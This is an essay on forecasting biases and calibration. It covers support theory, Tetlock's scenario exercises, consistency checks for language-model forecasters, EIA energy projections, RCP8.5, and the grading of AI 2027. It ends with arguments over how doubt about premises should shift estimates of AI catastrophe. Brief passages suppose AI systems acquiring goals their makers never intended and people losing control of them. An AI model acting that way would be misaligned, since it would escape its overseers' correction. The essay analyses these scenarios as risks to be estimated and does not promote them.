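A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. In Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault trees* (1978), people looked at a tree for a car that won't start and estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a tree with several branches missing. The missing causes belonged under "other problems", so the share for that branch should have risen by their combined share. Among mechanics it rose by only half that much, and people who weren't mechanics did much worse.

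Suppose the missing branches account for 40% of failures and "other problems" for 10%. The share for "other problems" should rise to 50%, but a mechanic who made this mistake would say 30% and spread the other 20 points over the branches still shown. People may have trusted whoever drew the tree to include the main causes, but that is a better excuse for the drivers than for the mechanics, who deal with the missing causes at work. Forecasters who look at a list of named scenarios while estimating the probability of everything else will probably set it too low.

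*Fault trees* also found that people judged a branch more important when the diagram split it into two. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some branches had only small effects.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains both results by saying that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, s, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is then:

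P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out what a description includes usually raises its support. Suppose three parties could win an election, and each has a support of 1 when named. A voter who is asked about the first party weighs it against "some other party wins". That description covers two parties but names neither, so its support is only 1.5 instead of 2. The voter therefore gives the first party a 1/2.5, or 40%, chance of winning. The other two parties also get 40% when the voter considers each in turn, so the total is 120%. But the voter gives a 60% chance that the first party will fail to win, so the probabilities of an event and its opposite still add up to 100%. People's answers in the experiments followed this pattern.

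Brenner and Koehler give two reasons why a list might raise support, with opposite implications for accuracy. Someone asked whether Joe will fly to Miami this year may forget that he could go on business as well as for pleasure, in which case listing both corrects an estimate that was too low. Or the person may have thought of both already, and seeing them in print makes them more prominent, which makes an accurate estimate too high. We can't tell which of these happened from a rise in the total alone.

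Listing examples doesn't always raise the judged probability of an event. Students gave "death from a natural cause" a lower probability when the question gave some unlikely natural causes as examples. But experience doesn't remove the usual increase. In one test, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people judged how likely it was that a missing person was outside the search area. Those who first went through five ways the person could have left the area gave a higher probability than those who first went through ways the person could still be inside.

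Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics lists about thirty things that could go wrong, much like a fault tree. Support theory predicts that such a list will raise the judged chance of failure, which agrees with Yudkowsky's suspicion. The theory doesn't establish whether Kaufman would have been too hopeful without the list.

### Tetlock's scenarios for Canada and Japan

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political forecasts from experts for nearly twenty years, had some of them work through detailed scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes the Canadian exercise, which took place around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. Experts gave probabilities to many branches, which combined election results, the referendum, an economic downturn and different levels of bitterness. Their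 probabilities had added up to 1.0 for the simple question, but across the branches they added up to 1.58 on average.

Tetlock's "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, had been more accurate than his "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. In this exercise the foxes did worst, with an average total of 2.09. A 2006 Econlib review of Tetlock's book adds that the exercise led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen, and that foxes who specialised in the subject were most affected. The hedgehogs avoided this error because they had dismissed the odd possibilities.

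Scenario exercises commonly end by making everyone adjust their numbers until they sum to one. The foxes' accuracy still fell to the hedgehogs' level after this adjustment. To see why, suppose an expert gives a united Canada 80% and a break-up 20%, then divides the break-up into four versions and gives each of them 15%. The total is now 140%. Dividing everything by 1.4 leaves a united Canada with 57% and a break-up with 43%, so the chance of a break-up has more than doubled without any new evidence. The adjustment makes the numbers consistent, but it removes less than half of the increase caused by listing the four versions separately.

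Canada didn't break up, so any exercise that raised forecasters' estimates of the probability of a break-up was going to make their forecasts look less accurate. The same exercise might have improved forecasts about the Soviet Union in 1988. The totals of 1.58 and 2.09 are errors whatever happened afterwards, but the evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy comes from forecasts about just two subjects.

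### Do stages make the answer too low?

Most of these experiments divide an outcome into alternatives, any one of which would produce it. Nate Silver divided Trump's nomination into stages that all had to happen, so the experiments don't directly test his mistake.

People who judge a chain of likely steps as a whole tend to overestimate the chance that all of them will happen. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. Most preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, than on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. Multiplying the chances of the seven draws gives 0.9^7, or 48%, so they had picked the slightly worse bet.

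Marble draws are independent, though, so they don't test Yudkowsky's claim that people update too little from one stage to the next. Tetlock's experts do seem to have updated too little, even after real surprises. Collins reports that the foxes among them changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount required by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence), and the hedgehogs by about 19%.

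For the restaurant with a 58% chance of passing five inspections, someone who raises the estimate for each later inspection by only 59% of the right amount gets 46%. Someone who raises it by only 19% of the right amount gets 37%, not much better than the 33% from treating the inspections as independent. These figures are only a rough indication of the size of the error, because nobody measured those fractions on a task like this one. If Yudkowsky is right that imagined surprises move people less than real ones, the error would be larger.

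### What helps

When Tetlock's experts estimated probabilities, few allowed for what would happen if their own understanding of the world were wrong. One possible remedy is to ask people for reasons they might be wrong. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tried this in 1980 with general-knowledge questions. People who wrote down a reason against their chosen answer became less overconfident, while writing a reason in favour made little difference. The scenario exercises were also meant to make experts doubt themselves, but they went badly, so it may matter whether someone considers one good objection or dozens of vivid stories.

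A forecasting tournament that began in 2011 provided a better test, using real events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people to receive scenario training, probability training or none. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training encouraged people to consider more possible futures, but also warned them not to overpredict change or assign a complete set of outcomes a total probability above 100%. Collins notes in *Better forecasting* that it also included exploring one's assumptions. Probability training taught people to look at how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

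Both courses improved accuracy in the first year, probability training more than scenario training. The tournament used the Brier score, a squared error that here runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. For people working alone, the average score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. These gains are small, but the training took only 45 minutes. In the final week, teams with scenario training scored slightly worse than teams with no training, 0.24 against 0.22. Mellers and colleagues kept only probability training for the second year.

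The result is some evidence that checking key assumptions helps, but exploring assumptions was only one part of the course. The course also taught people to add up their probabilities, and any part of it could have produced the gain.

Changing the question can help more than training the person. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher than the first for 65% of the students. In other groups, the experimenters changed the question in one or both of two ways:

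| Question | Students making the mistake |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| "How many of the 100 men" | 25% |
| Both changes | 11% |

Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. In this case most of the mistakes did disappear. The second row is encouraging for people who multiply the probabilities of their premises, because estimating one part separately before judging the combination roughly halved the errors. However, forecasters can't count futures the way someone could count the men in a survey, so a forecaster who pictures a hundred futures has to make them up.

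### AI forecasters

A language model can answer thousands of related questions without remembering its earlier answers, so its inconsistencies are easy to measure. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models from that year against ten rules of probability in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. These included the rule of total probability, used to calculate the port authority's 58%, and the rule for multiplying the probability of one premise by the probability of the next given the first.

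OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, often gave probabilities that broke the rule of total probability or the multiplication rule. A set of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini failed the first rule 47% of the time and the second 41% of the time. On questions based on news articles, the figures were 45% and 66%. It failed even the simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, more than half the time.

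Models that followed the multiplication rule more closely were usually better forecasters. The correlation between breaking this rule and forecasting error was between 0.69 and 0.92, depending on the questions and the measure. For the total probability rule, the correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.77. These correlations may exist only because better models are better at both tasks. When Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's answers to fit one rule, the model followed that rule more closely, but its forecasts didn't reliably improve. A model could also pass several of the consistency checks by answering 50% to every question.

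Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model that they connected to a news search. Its raw forecasts were still inconsistent, with an average squared error of 0.05 for a question and its opposite and 0.22 for complete sets of three or more outcomes. People also do better with opposites than with longer lists, though squared errors don't show whether the model's totals were too high, as people's are.

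They then tried several ways of making related forecasts agree and measured the effect on the Brier score. Moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set improved it by 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile them produced perfectly consistent forecasts that scored 4% worse. The best method used a small model trained to read the forecaster's reasoning for every question in the set, and it improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the gain was 2.7%. This fits what happened to Tetlock's foxes, since an inconsistency shows that some number is wrong, but you need the reasons to tell which. However, averaging ten answers to the original question improved the score by 6.6%, so part of the gain may come from asking more often.

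Some of these errors are disappearing. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally break Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code. These abilities could remove the problem Yudkowsky describes, of updating too little between stages, when the starting probabilities are known, as they were in this test. A forecaster of AI catastrophe would still have to supply those probabilities.

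### The missing experiment

Very little of this evidence concerns events many years away. The analysts in Istanbul forecast at most 18 months ahead, and the tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Some evidence suggests that splitting up a possibility changes judgements more when the event is further off, which would make the problem worse for long-range forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and nuclear weapons against the world of 2022, but they were studying how much expertise helped, not the effects of detail or decomposition. So the experiments give reasons to distrust both a vivid scenario and a long list of stages, but they don't provide a correction for Carlsmith's 5%.

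Resolving the dispute would take an experiment that randomly assigns forecasters to three groups, has them all forecast the same events, and compares their forecasts with what happens. One group would give each event a single probability. A second would do so after reading a detailed story that ends with the event. A third would estimate the probability of each stage given the earlier ones, and the organisers would multiply the answers without showing the forecasters the product. Every stage should be necessary for the event, as when a new drug must pass its remaining trials before it can win approval. Otherwise the third group would also have to estimate the other routes to the event, and a low total might only mean that it had missed some.

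Suppose there are 200 unrelated events, and the first group gives them an average probability of 20% while the third group's products average 12%. The first group expects 40 events to happen and the third expects 24. Luck would typically shift the count by only five or six, so the result would probably show which group was closer. Comparing events with three, six and twelve stages would be a stronger test of Yudkowsky's claim, because he expects the shortfall to grow with the number of stages.

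A small version could start at once with AI forecasters. The multiplication check already asks a model for the probability of a first event, of a second event given the first, and of both together. Its score measures how far the product of the first two probabilities is from the third, which the model gives directly. Once the events have resolved, someone could also score the product and the direct answer against what happened to see which was closer, although people might not make the same errors as the models.

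## How central forecasts have fared

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but many old forecasts can now be compared with what happened. These comparisons help with another dispute, about how often key assumptions fail and therefore how much probability a forecaster should leave for futures that nobody has described. They can't show whether stories or stages distort people's judgement.

### American energy projections

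The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published long-range energy projections since 1982, usually with a central "reference case" and higher and lower cases. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994), in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, compared EIA's 1983, 1985 and 1987 projections for the year 1990 with what happened, covering over 170 parts of the US energy economy.

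EIA hadn't said how likely its ranges were to contain the true figure. The researchers assumed 68%, the chance that a value from a bell curve falls within one standard deviation of the middle, so they treated half the width of a range as one standard deviation. For example, if the reference case was 100, the range ran from 90 to 110, and the true figure was 125, the projection missed by 25, or 2.5 half-widths. Any miss of more than one half-width put the true figure outside the range.

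If the errors followed a bell curve, about 32% of misses would be above 1 and 0.3% above 3. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, fitted a curve to the actual misses, which implies that about 72% are above 1 and 35% above 3. Projections made three years ahead did no better on this measure than those made seven years ahead. Their errors were somewhat smaller, but EIA had also given them narrower ranges.

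These figures exclude about a quarter of the sectors (47 of 182 in the 1983 projections), where the miss was more than 100 half-widths. Shlyakhter dropped them because no reasonable choice of inputs could have made EIA's model produce the right answer. With them included, roughly four outcomes in five fell outside the range. Some of the dropped sectors may have had a very narrow range rather than a huge error. For example, if the range was 99.9 to 100.1, a true figure of 111 would be a miss of more than 100 half-widths.

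Shlyakhter found something similar in the United Nations' 1972 population projections for 1985. He set aside 31 of 164 countries because their errors were so extreme, often after unexpected migration. Shlyakhter (1993) says in *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors* that such cases can count as the use of a wrong model. The excluded shares, a quarter of energy sectors and a fifth of countries, are therefore estimates of how often the model itself failed. They are very rough because the cut-off was 100 half-widths for energy and only 10 for population.

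His remedy, in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994), is to multiply every stated range by a safety factor taken from past errors. For large misses in the energy data, his curve is close to a simple formula:

share of misses above x ≈ e^(−x/2.98)

The share falls to 5% when x is 8.9, so a range of 90 to 110 would have to become 11 to 189 to have a 95% chance of containing the truth. A range that wide is of little use to a company deciding whether to build a power station. Physicists also need a correction, though a smaller one. In the measurements Shlyakhter studied, the true value was more than two standard errors from the measured value 15 to 30% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

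### Building a range from past errors

A forecaster with a long enough record can ignore the stated ranges and use its past errors directly. Suppose the port authority has made six forecasts of its cargo five years ahead. Three were too high, by 5%, 10% and 15%, and three were too low by the same amounts.

The errors have a standard deviation of about 12%. If they follow a bell curve, a range that should contain the true figure 80% of the time must allow for errors of 1.28 standard deviations, or about 15%, in each direction. Suppose the new forecast is 200 million tonnes. If that is 15% too high, the true figure is 200/1.15, or 174 million. If it is 15% too low, the true figure is 200/0.85, or 235 million. The authority should therefore publish a range of 174 to 235 million tonnes. It needs a separate calculation for each forecast horizon, since errors grow the further ahead it forecasts.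 For prices, it should use the logarithm of forecast divided by outcome, because a price can triple but can't fall by more than 100%.

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested this method on 18 of EIA's quantities, including gas prices and electricity sales. They used the record up to 2002 to build ranges for the outlooks of 2003 to 2014. On average, EIA's lowest and highest scenarios enclosed only 14% of the actual values, so a reader who treated them as the limits of what could happen would usually have been wrong. EIA never promised that its scenarios would enclose the actual values, and each one changes only a few inputs. Bell curves based on past errors scored significantly better than the scenarios for nearly all the quantities, on a measure that counts both narrowness and accuracy.

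Kaack and colleagues also tried correcting the forecasts for past bias, which mostly made them worse. A forecaster whose past forecasts were too high may well forecast too low in the next decade, so the size of past errors is a better guide to future errors than their direction.

The method's weakness is that it assumes future errors will resemble past ones. All six of the port's forecasts came due while the canal was open, so the range of 174 to 235 million applies only if the canal stays open. If it closes and cargo drops to 100 million, the forecast will have been 100% too high, an error of more than eight standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the bell curve. The probability of closure can't be calculated from the past errors. If it is 20%, and closure would almost certainly push cargo below 174 million, the chance of a figure below the range is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2, or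 28%, instead of 10%.

From about 2008, American drillers extracted far more gas, and then oil, from shale than EIA had assumed. EIA's forecast errors before 2003 include nothing comparable. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) reports that gas production in some years exceeded even the case that assumed plentiful supply. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) reports that every reference case from 1998 to 2018 projected that the United States would remain a net importer of petroleum through 2020. The country became a net exporter in late 2019. The 2022 retrospective also publishes standard deviations calculated by Kaack's method.

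EIA's assumption that laws won't change also proved false. In the reference case, tax credits for wind and solar power expire on schedule, but Congress extended them several times, and EIA's projections for wind and solar were too low.

A failed assumption doesn't make every forecast inaccurate. Electricity prices stayed close to the reference case because cheap gas and cheaper renewables offset other costs that EIA had expected to push prices up. But projections of coal-fired electricity since 2007 were too high 98% of the time. So the coal forecast depended much more on assumptions about shale gas than the electricity price forecast did.

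### A worst case that became the main case

Climate researchers made a different mistake by treating an extreme scenario as the central one. RCP8.5, the highest of the IPCC's four pathways, is named after the extra heating it produces in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. It combines a population of 12 billion, slow technical progress and heavy coal use. Its makers chose it from the upper end of the published scenarios, but many people took it to be "business as usual" because it was the only one of the four without climate policy. Climate modellers also had a good reason to use it often, since strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation.

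Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in January 2020 that researchers could keep using the emissions pathway RCP8.5 but should stop presenting it as the likely outcome. They pointed out that it requires coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. It leads to nearly 5°C of warming, whereas they thought the policies of the time would lead to about 3°C.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it was still the most useful one for judging risks up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on uncertain land-use figures, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below the pathway. The match is weak evidence in any case, because the four pathways had barely separated by 2020. Other defenders argue, more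 convincingly, that thawing permafrost and similar effects could bring severe warming even if emissions are lower.

The scenarios that Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed for the next generation of climate models have largely settled the dispute over emissions. Their highest scenario has lower emissions than the previous highest scenario, which they call implausible given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends. RCP8.5 may still have been a reasonable worst case in 2011, when nobody knew how cheap solar panels would become. Its critics wrote that coal use had probably peaked in 2013, but it has since reached new records, though it is nowhere near the fivefold growth in RCP8.5.

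### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* can be checked unusually early for a central scenario because it gives many figures for particular months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a "pace of progress" for each of its numerical predictions about 2025. A pace of 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means that they moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% and judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In July they added a note raising the 65% to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90%.

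The individual results vary a lot. The story had AI's score on a test of fixing real software faults rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the story had companies worth that much four months earlier.

Combining such results requires debatable choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gives between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the type of average. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse guide. The time horizon of AI systems, probably the most important measure, grew at 66% of the pace of the curve they originally published. That curve contained an error, and growth was at 104% of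 the pace in a central run of the model the curve was supposed to be based on.

Some of the data are also the writers' own estimates. They graded AI's speed-up of software research as behind schedule mainly because they now think the speed-up in early 2025 was smaller than they had believed. They guessed that no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were extremely unsure. People grading their own scenario can easily be too generous, though these writers published a disappointing result and the spreadsheet behind it. For comparison, respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 also overestimated progress on the software test, and they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

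In the story, the advance from automated programming to superintelligence begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, and at 75% it would begin in August 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought mid-2028 more likely because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts later during 2025, then brought them forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The table shows their median dates for an automated coder.

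| Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts in April mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Both had estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that reduction alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

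A forecaster whose dates always slipped in the same direction could have predicted the slip and allowed for it. Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier, as one would expect from a forecaster without that fault. But his median moved by about two years between January and August, so the exact date he gives in any one month is too unstable to plan around.

### A wrong date or a failed assumption?

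Events have moved at three quarters of the speed described in *AI 2027*, so its dates are wrong. If the rest of the scenario is sound, later dates would correct it. Later dates would not correct the old petroleum projections, which described a country that depended on imports, because that dependence would not have returned with time. Errors in timing call for a wider range of dates, while errors about the outcome call for more probability on different futures.

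While an event is merely late, the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that an assumption holds, in which case a milestone is equally likely to arrive in each of the next five years. If the assumption is false, the milestone will never arrive. After three years without it, the chance that the assumption is false has risen from 20% to 38%:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.38

After four years it is 56%. A delay is therefore some evidence that an assumption failed, but the strength of that evidence depends on how wide a range of dates the forecaster gave at the start.

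The most important assumptions in *AI 2027* are that AI that can automate programming will greatly speed up AI research, and that it may acquire goals its makers never intended. Revenue and test scores in 2025 don't test either assumption. The estimated speed-up of research comes closest to testing the first, and it was behind the scenario's schedule.

### How much to leave for everything else

The energy and population records suggest that when a forecast runs for several years and its scenarios are narrow, a 5% probability for futures outside those scenarios is usually too low. About 20% is a more reasonable starting point, judging by the shares that Shlyakhter had to set aside. Broader scenarios need less, since a forecast that says only that cargo will rise or fall leaves out almost nothing.

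These records contain less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Shale drilling threw off the projections for oil, gas, coal and imports together, so forecasts of 18 quantities provide far fewer than 18 independent tests. Two or three big surprises could account for most of the errors in a decade, and the next decade might have none.

People also tend to study the forecasts that went wrong. The oil price collapse that Draper used as an example and the Federal Reserve's mild scenarios of 2007 are well known because events turned out much worse than the forecasters had imagined. Suppose 20 out of 100 central forecasts fail, and researchers write about half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. They will publish ten failures and eight successes, and a reader will conclude that most such forecasts fail. EIA's reviews largely avoid this problem because they cover the same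 quantities in edition after edition, including unremarkable ones like nuclear power, where the average error was about 4%. Shlyakhter, however, dropped the worst errors, which biases his curve the other way.

None of this tests a claim about catastrophe. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that AI will destroy humanity and another gives 1%, but both thought there was a 60% chance that 2025 would go roughly as it did. By Bayes' rule, they should stay at 50% and 1%, because both views made the year equally likely. The two endings of *AI 2027* share all the events of 2025, so the grade of 65% applies equally to the one in which AI kills almost everyone and the one in which it doesn't. Faster progress does make Carlsmith's first premise more likely, but the superforecasters disagreed with him mostly about whether people would lose control of powerful AI, and gas prices and programming test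 scores are almost no evidence about that.

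## Whether doubt about the premises lowers an estimate of catastrophe

A person can find the central argument for AI catastrophe convincing and still think it may be wrong. How far that doubt should lower their estimate depends on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails (the fallback risk). Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments also uses this number. In this table, the chance of catastrophe if the argument holds is 90%.

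| Chance that the argument holds | Fallback risk 2% | Fallback risk 20% | Fallback risk 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 83% | 87% |
| 70% | 64% | 69% | 81% |
| 30% | 28% | 41% | 69% |
| 10% | 11% | 27% | 63% |

The 64%, for example, is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.02. Doubt lowers the estimate in every column because all three fallback risks are below 90%, but it can't lower the estimate below the fallback risk. Two people who are 90% sure of the argument differ by at most six points, but they can differ by 52 points if they are only 10% sure. The less someone trusts the argument, the more their estimate depends on the fallback risk, which people on both sides often leave unstated.

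### Doubt as reassurance

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, points out that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels knew much about what they would lead to. He expects AI to be just as disruptive and thinks that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" to predictions of doom. He also thinks that arguing about the subject makes people too pessimistic. In his view, it is easier to describe destruction than to see how a whole society will keep working, so disaster seems more likely the longer people reason from scratch.

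Cowen calls AI catastrophe a distant possibility, like every other specific future. This is true of any one story about how AI kills everyone, but a great many stories end in catastrophe and a great many end in survival. We can't work out how to divide the probability between the two groups just by being agnostic about the details. Cowen seems to put most of it on survival because earlier technologies did more good than harm. That record is a reason for a low fallback risk, but applying it to AI is a long-range prediction of the kind he says nobody can make.

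Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, and if Americans wait, they may get a Chinese version of the same problem. He is comparing AI with the alternatives, so his argument could succeed even if AI were quite dangerous. If going ahead carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and holding back carried 9%, AI's benefits would only have to outweigh the one additional percentage point of risk. But Cowen would need some idea of both risks to use this argument.

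Other sceptics distrust long arguments made of imprecise concepts. For example, even if an AI of unlimited power would be dangerous and AI keeps getting more powerful, it doesn't follow that the systems of the next decade will be dangerous. Sceptics also argue that people who find the idea absurd seldom spend years rebutting it, so the worried side would have more polished arguments even if it were wrong.

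These are good reasons to trust the argument less, which means moving down the rows of the table, but they don't help to choose a column. If someone's trust drops from 70% to 30%, their estimate of catastrophe falls from 64% to 28% with the lowest fallback risk, but only from 81% to 69% with the highest.

People who argue for a low estimate often cite the record of failed prophecies. Liam Robins, then a mathematics student interested in AI policy, did this in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025). Religious prophets, Malthusians (who expected population to outrun food) and people who feared nuclear war have all predicted the end of humanity, and none has been right so far.

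A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), Robins withdrew the argument. One reason was that if any such prophecy had come true, nobody would be left to count it. That is correct for extinction, but many of the same people also predicted famines and wars that would have left survivors, and their record on those is still some evidence. His other reason was that most of the prophets were cranks, whereas leading AI researchers are worried about AI. He thinks nuclear weapons are the only other technology whose own experts gave such warnings. One comparable case can't support a fallback risk of either 2% or 60%.

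### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and few people would find that uncertainty comforting.

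Alexander considered three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument. The first is that things hardly ever kill humanity, so we should assume that AI won't either unless someone gives a very good argument that it will. Alexander replied that this depends on which cases we count. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he also counted about a dozen times that a more intelligent species replaced the one it came from, as *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*, which suggests a risk near 100%. Neither comparison is very close, because nobody designed *Homo erectus* and none of the inventions could make plans.

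The second version is that extinction has a 1% chance if it is one of a hundred things that could happen. In the starship example, the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, and a person could make extinction seem less likely just by thinking of additional harmless reasons for the visit. The third version is that an unproven danger should be given a probability of zero. Alexander compared this with doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

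Alexander's rule is that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability, and that any other figure needs an argument. The rule has the same weakness as counting reasons for the aliens' visit. Suppose a totally uncertain person considers three statements: AI will kill everyone, AI will take power but leave people alive, and people will stay in charge. At most one can be true, but under the rule their probabilities add up to 150%. Alexander didn't rely on the rule for his own estimate, which was 33% after a lot of thought. A reader who does rely on it is choosing a fallback risk of 50% without an argument, much as Cowen's readers may choose one near zero.

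The researcher Ben Garfinkel has suggested that different starting points explain much of the wide range in estimates of AI risk. Some worried people ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, which assumes a high estimate that stands until evidence lowers it. Garfinkel starts with a low estimate and wants evidence before raising it. The evidence is so hard to interpret that neither side's estimate moves very far.

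He also thinks that when people first hear of a possible threat to humanity, they might reasonably give it about a 10% chance, while expecting a 90% chance that understanding it better would make them less worried. That expectation is not a reason to worry less now. For example, if there is a 90% chance of good news that would lower the estimate to 2%, and a 10% chance of bad news that would raise it to 82%, the average is still 10%.

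0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10

A person who estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe will probably be reassured as the risk becomes clearer, but should still say 10% today. Researchers have already clarified much of the risk from climate change. They mostly haven't done so for AI, and Garfinkel thinks this may be why AI worries people more.

### Failing by default

Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, defended high estimates in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (2023) by distinguishing things that succeed by default from things that fail by default. Passenger flights succeed by default, since a crash usually takes several independent failures at once, such as bad weather, a garbled radio message and a pilot who skips part of a checklist. A new computer program usually fails the first time someone runs it, and fixing one bug often leaves another that would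 have crashed the program by itself.

According to Langosco, things tend to fail by default when people try them for the first time or when a competent adversary tries to break them. He thinks both conditions apply to AGI, and his view is close to Soares's claim that humanity survives only if many things go right. If so, ignorance is a reason to worry. Similarly, a head of computer security who thinks the company's system is almost certainly insecure won't be comforted by their own incomplete understanding of it.

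Langosco had often heard people answer a high estimate of the risk by saying that the future is hard to predict. In one conversation this was meant to lower the risk from about 10% to 0.5%, and in another from 90% to 10%. He objected that general uncertainty is no basis for choosing how far to lower the estimate, and that an optimist should give specific reasons, such as a way for governments to delay AGI for forty years while researchers make it safe.

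He accepted that someone whose model gives a 99% chance of doom should lower it a little, and sketched how such a person might reach 90%. They think their model is almost certainly wrong, but that most of the ways it could be wrong would make things worse. The ten points come from a collection of possible good surprises, such as strict regulation or a breakthrough in understanding what goes on inside AI systems. The fallback risk this implies depends on how far the person trusts the model:

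| Chance that the model is right | Fallback risk needed for a total of 90% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 10% | 89% |

A person who calls the model "almost certainly wrong" is near the bottom of this table, where nearly all of the 90% comes from the fallback risk. The arithmetic is correct, but criticizing the model's details will barely change the estimate, because the person expects about the same risk whether or not the model is right.

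Several commenters on Langosco's post saw this as the weak point. One didn't see how anyone could conclude that failure is the default without first assuming a superintelligence with more or less random goals, which is the point in dispute. Another compared the situation to a bomb made from a chemical that nobody has yet produced. In that comparison, Langosco's surprises affect whether people could defuse the bomb, but sceptics doubt that anyone can make the chemical or that it would explode. Langosco agreed that his post couldn't convince a sceptic by itself and that the case for failure by default needs a separate argument.

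Splitting the ways the argument could fail into named cases lets someone who disagrees with the estimate say which case deserves more weight. Suppose someone gives the argument a 70% chance of holding and divides the other 30% equally among three possibilities. In the first, AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, and the risk is about zero. In the second, AI is powerful but easy to control, and there is a 10% risk that people misuse it disastrously. In the third, AI is dangerous in a way the argument didn't describe, and the risk is 60%. If the argument fails, the risk is the average of these three, or about 23%. Combined with a 90% risk if the argument holds, this gives a total risk of about 70%.

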